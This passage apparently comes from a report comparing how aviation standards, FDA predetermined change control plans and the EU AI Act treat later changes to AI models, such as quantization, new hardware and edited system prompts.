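These tests do not prove that the difference stays within the limit on every input. If the 4,288 samples were independent draws from real flights, finding no violation would show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 0.07%. Valot and colleagues suggest adding such a probability to the model description. They also argue that the test data may be the wrong sample for this, since engineers chose it to measure accuracy and not to provoke rounding errors.

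The allowance also applies only to the measures used to calculate it. The error on one input can be large even when the average error is 0.07. For a classifier, engineers could use the allowed difference as δ in the margin condition only if they proved that the actual difference stays within it for every input the proof covers.

### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices get some future changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Foley's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains that the maker can then carry out these changes without a separate authorisation for each significant one.

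The FDA issued its final guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found it close to the earlier draft, although the FDA had broadened the title from machine learning to AI. The current version, dated August 2025, is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Ballard Spahr's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* confirms that an update covered by such a plan needs no new marketing application.

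According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should describe the following:

- the changes the maker intends to make
- how it will develop, validate and implement them
- an assessment of their impact

Suppose a maker sells software that detects tumours in scans. Under its plan, the maker may retrain the software on new scans and release the new version to hospitals, as long as that version finds at least 92% of the tumours in a fixed test set.

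If an engineer also converts the network to INT8 so that it runs on a cheaper computer, the plan covers that change only if the change is listed there. Otherwise, the maker would have to work out under the ordinary rules whether it needs a new authorisation. The plan should also state which version the maker will test. If the maker tests the fp32 network and ships the INT8 one, the 93% result was not measured on the software that hospitals use.

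The aviation rules and the FDA's plans differ most in how they treat later changes.

| Regime | What the regulator or standard assesses | What counts as a change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 02 | The trained model and the inference model on its platform | Any conversion or optimisation, or a new platform or development environment | Tests on the target, preserved properties and an impact analysis for later changes |
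| ED-324 (draft) | The model and its data processing, up to level C | Any step from the model description to the target | Evidence that the target preserves the trained model's behaviour |
| FDA change control plan | The device and a list of planned changes | Any significant modification, whether or not the plan covers it | The validation set out in the plan, or the ordinary approval process if the plan does not cover the change |

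### General-purpose models

These regimes assume a system with a defined purpose. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and its developer may run it on several kinds of chip with different system prompts.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of the models with the greatest potential for large-scale harm to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and to document adversarial testing. It does not mention quantization, new hardware or new system prompts. It leaves the details to codes of practice and technical standards, so whether one of these changes requires a new evaluation depends on those documents and on what each company promises in its own safety framework.

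Aviation's approach would catch many of the changes described earlier. Moving Claude from one type of chip to another would count as a new platform, and the rewritten sampling code of August 2025 would have needed an impact analysis. But a full reassessment after every software update would be slow for a service that changes this often. A list of approved changes, as in the FDA's plans, might be more practical. A developer could list the chips and number formats it intends to use, and run the same safety tests on each combination before serving it to users.

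Changes to system prompts would be harder to list in advance. A rule that exempted minor wording changes would probably have exempted the 100-word limit that lowered the quality of Claude Code's answers.
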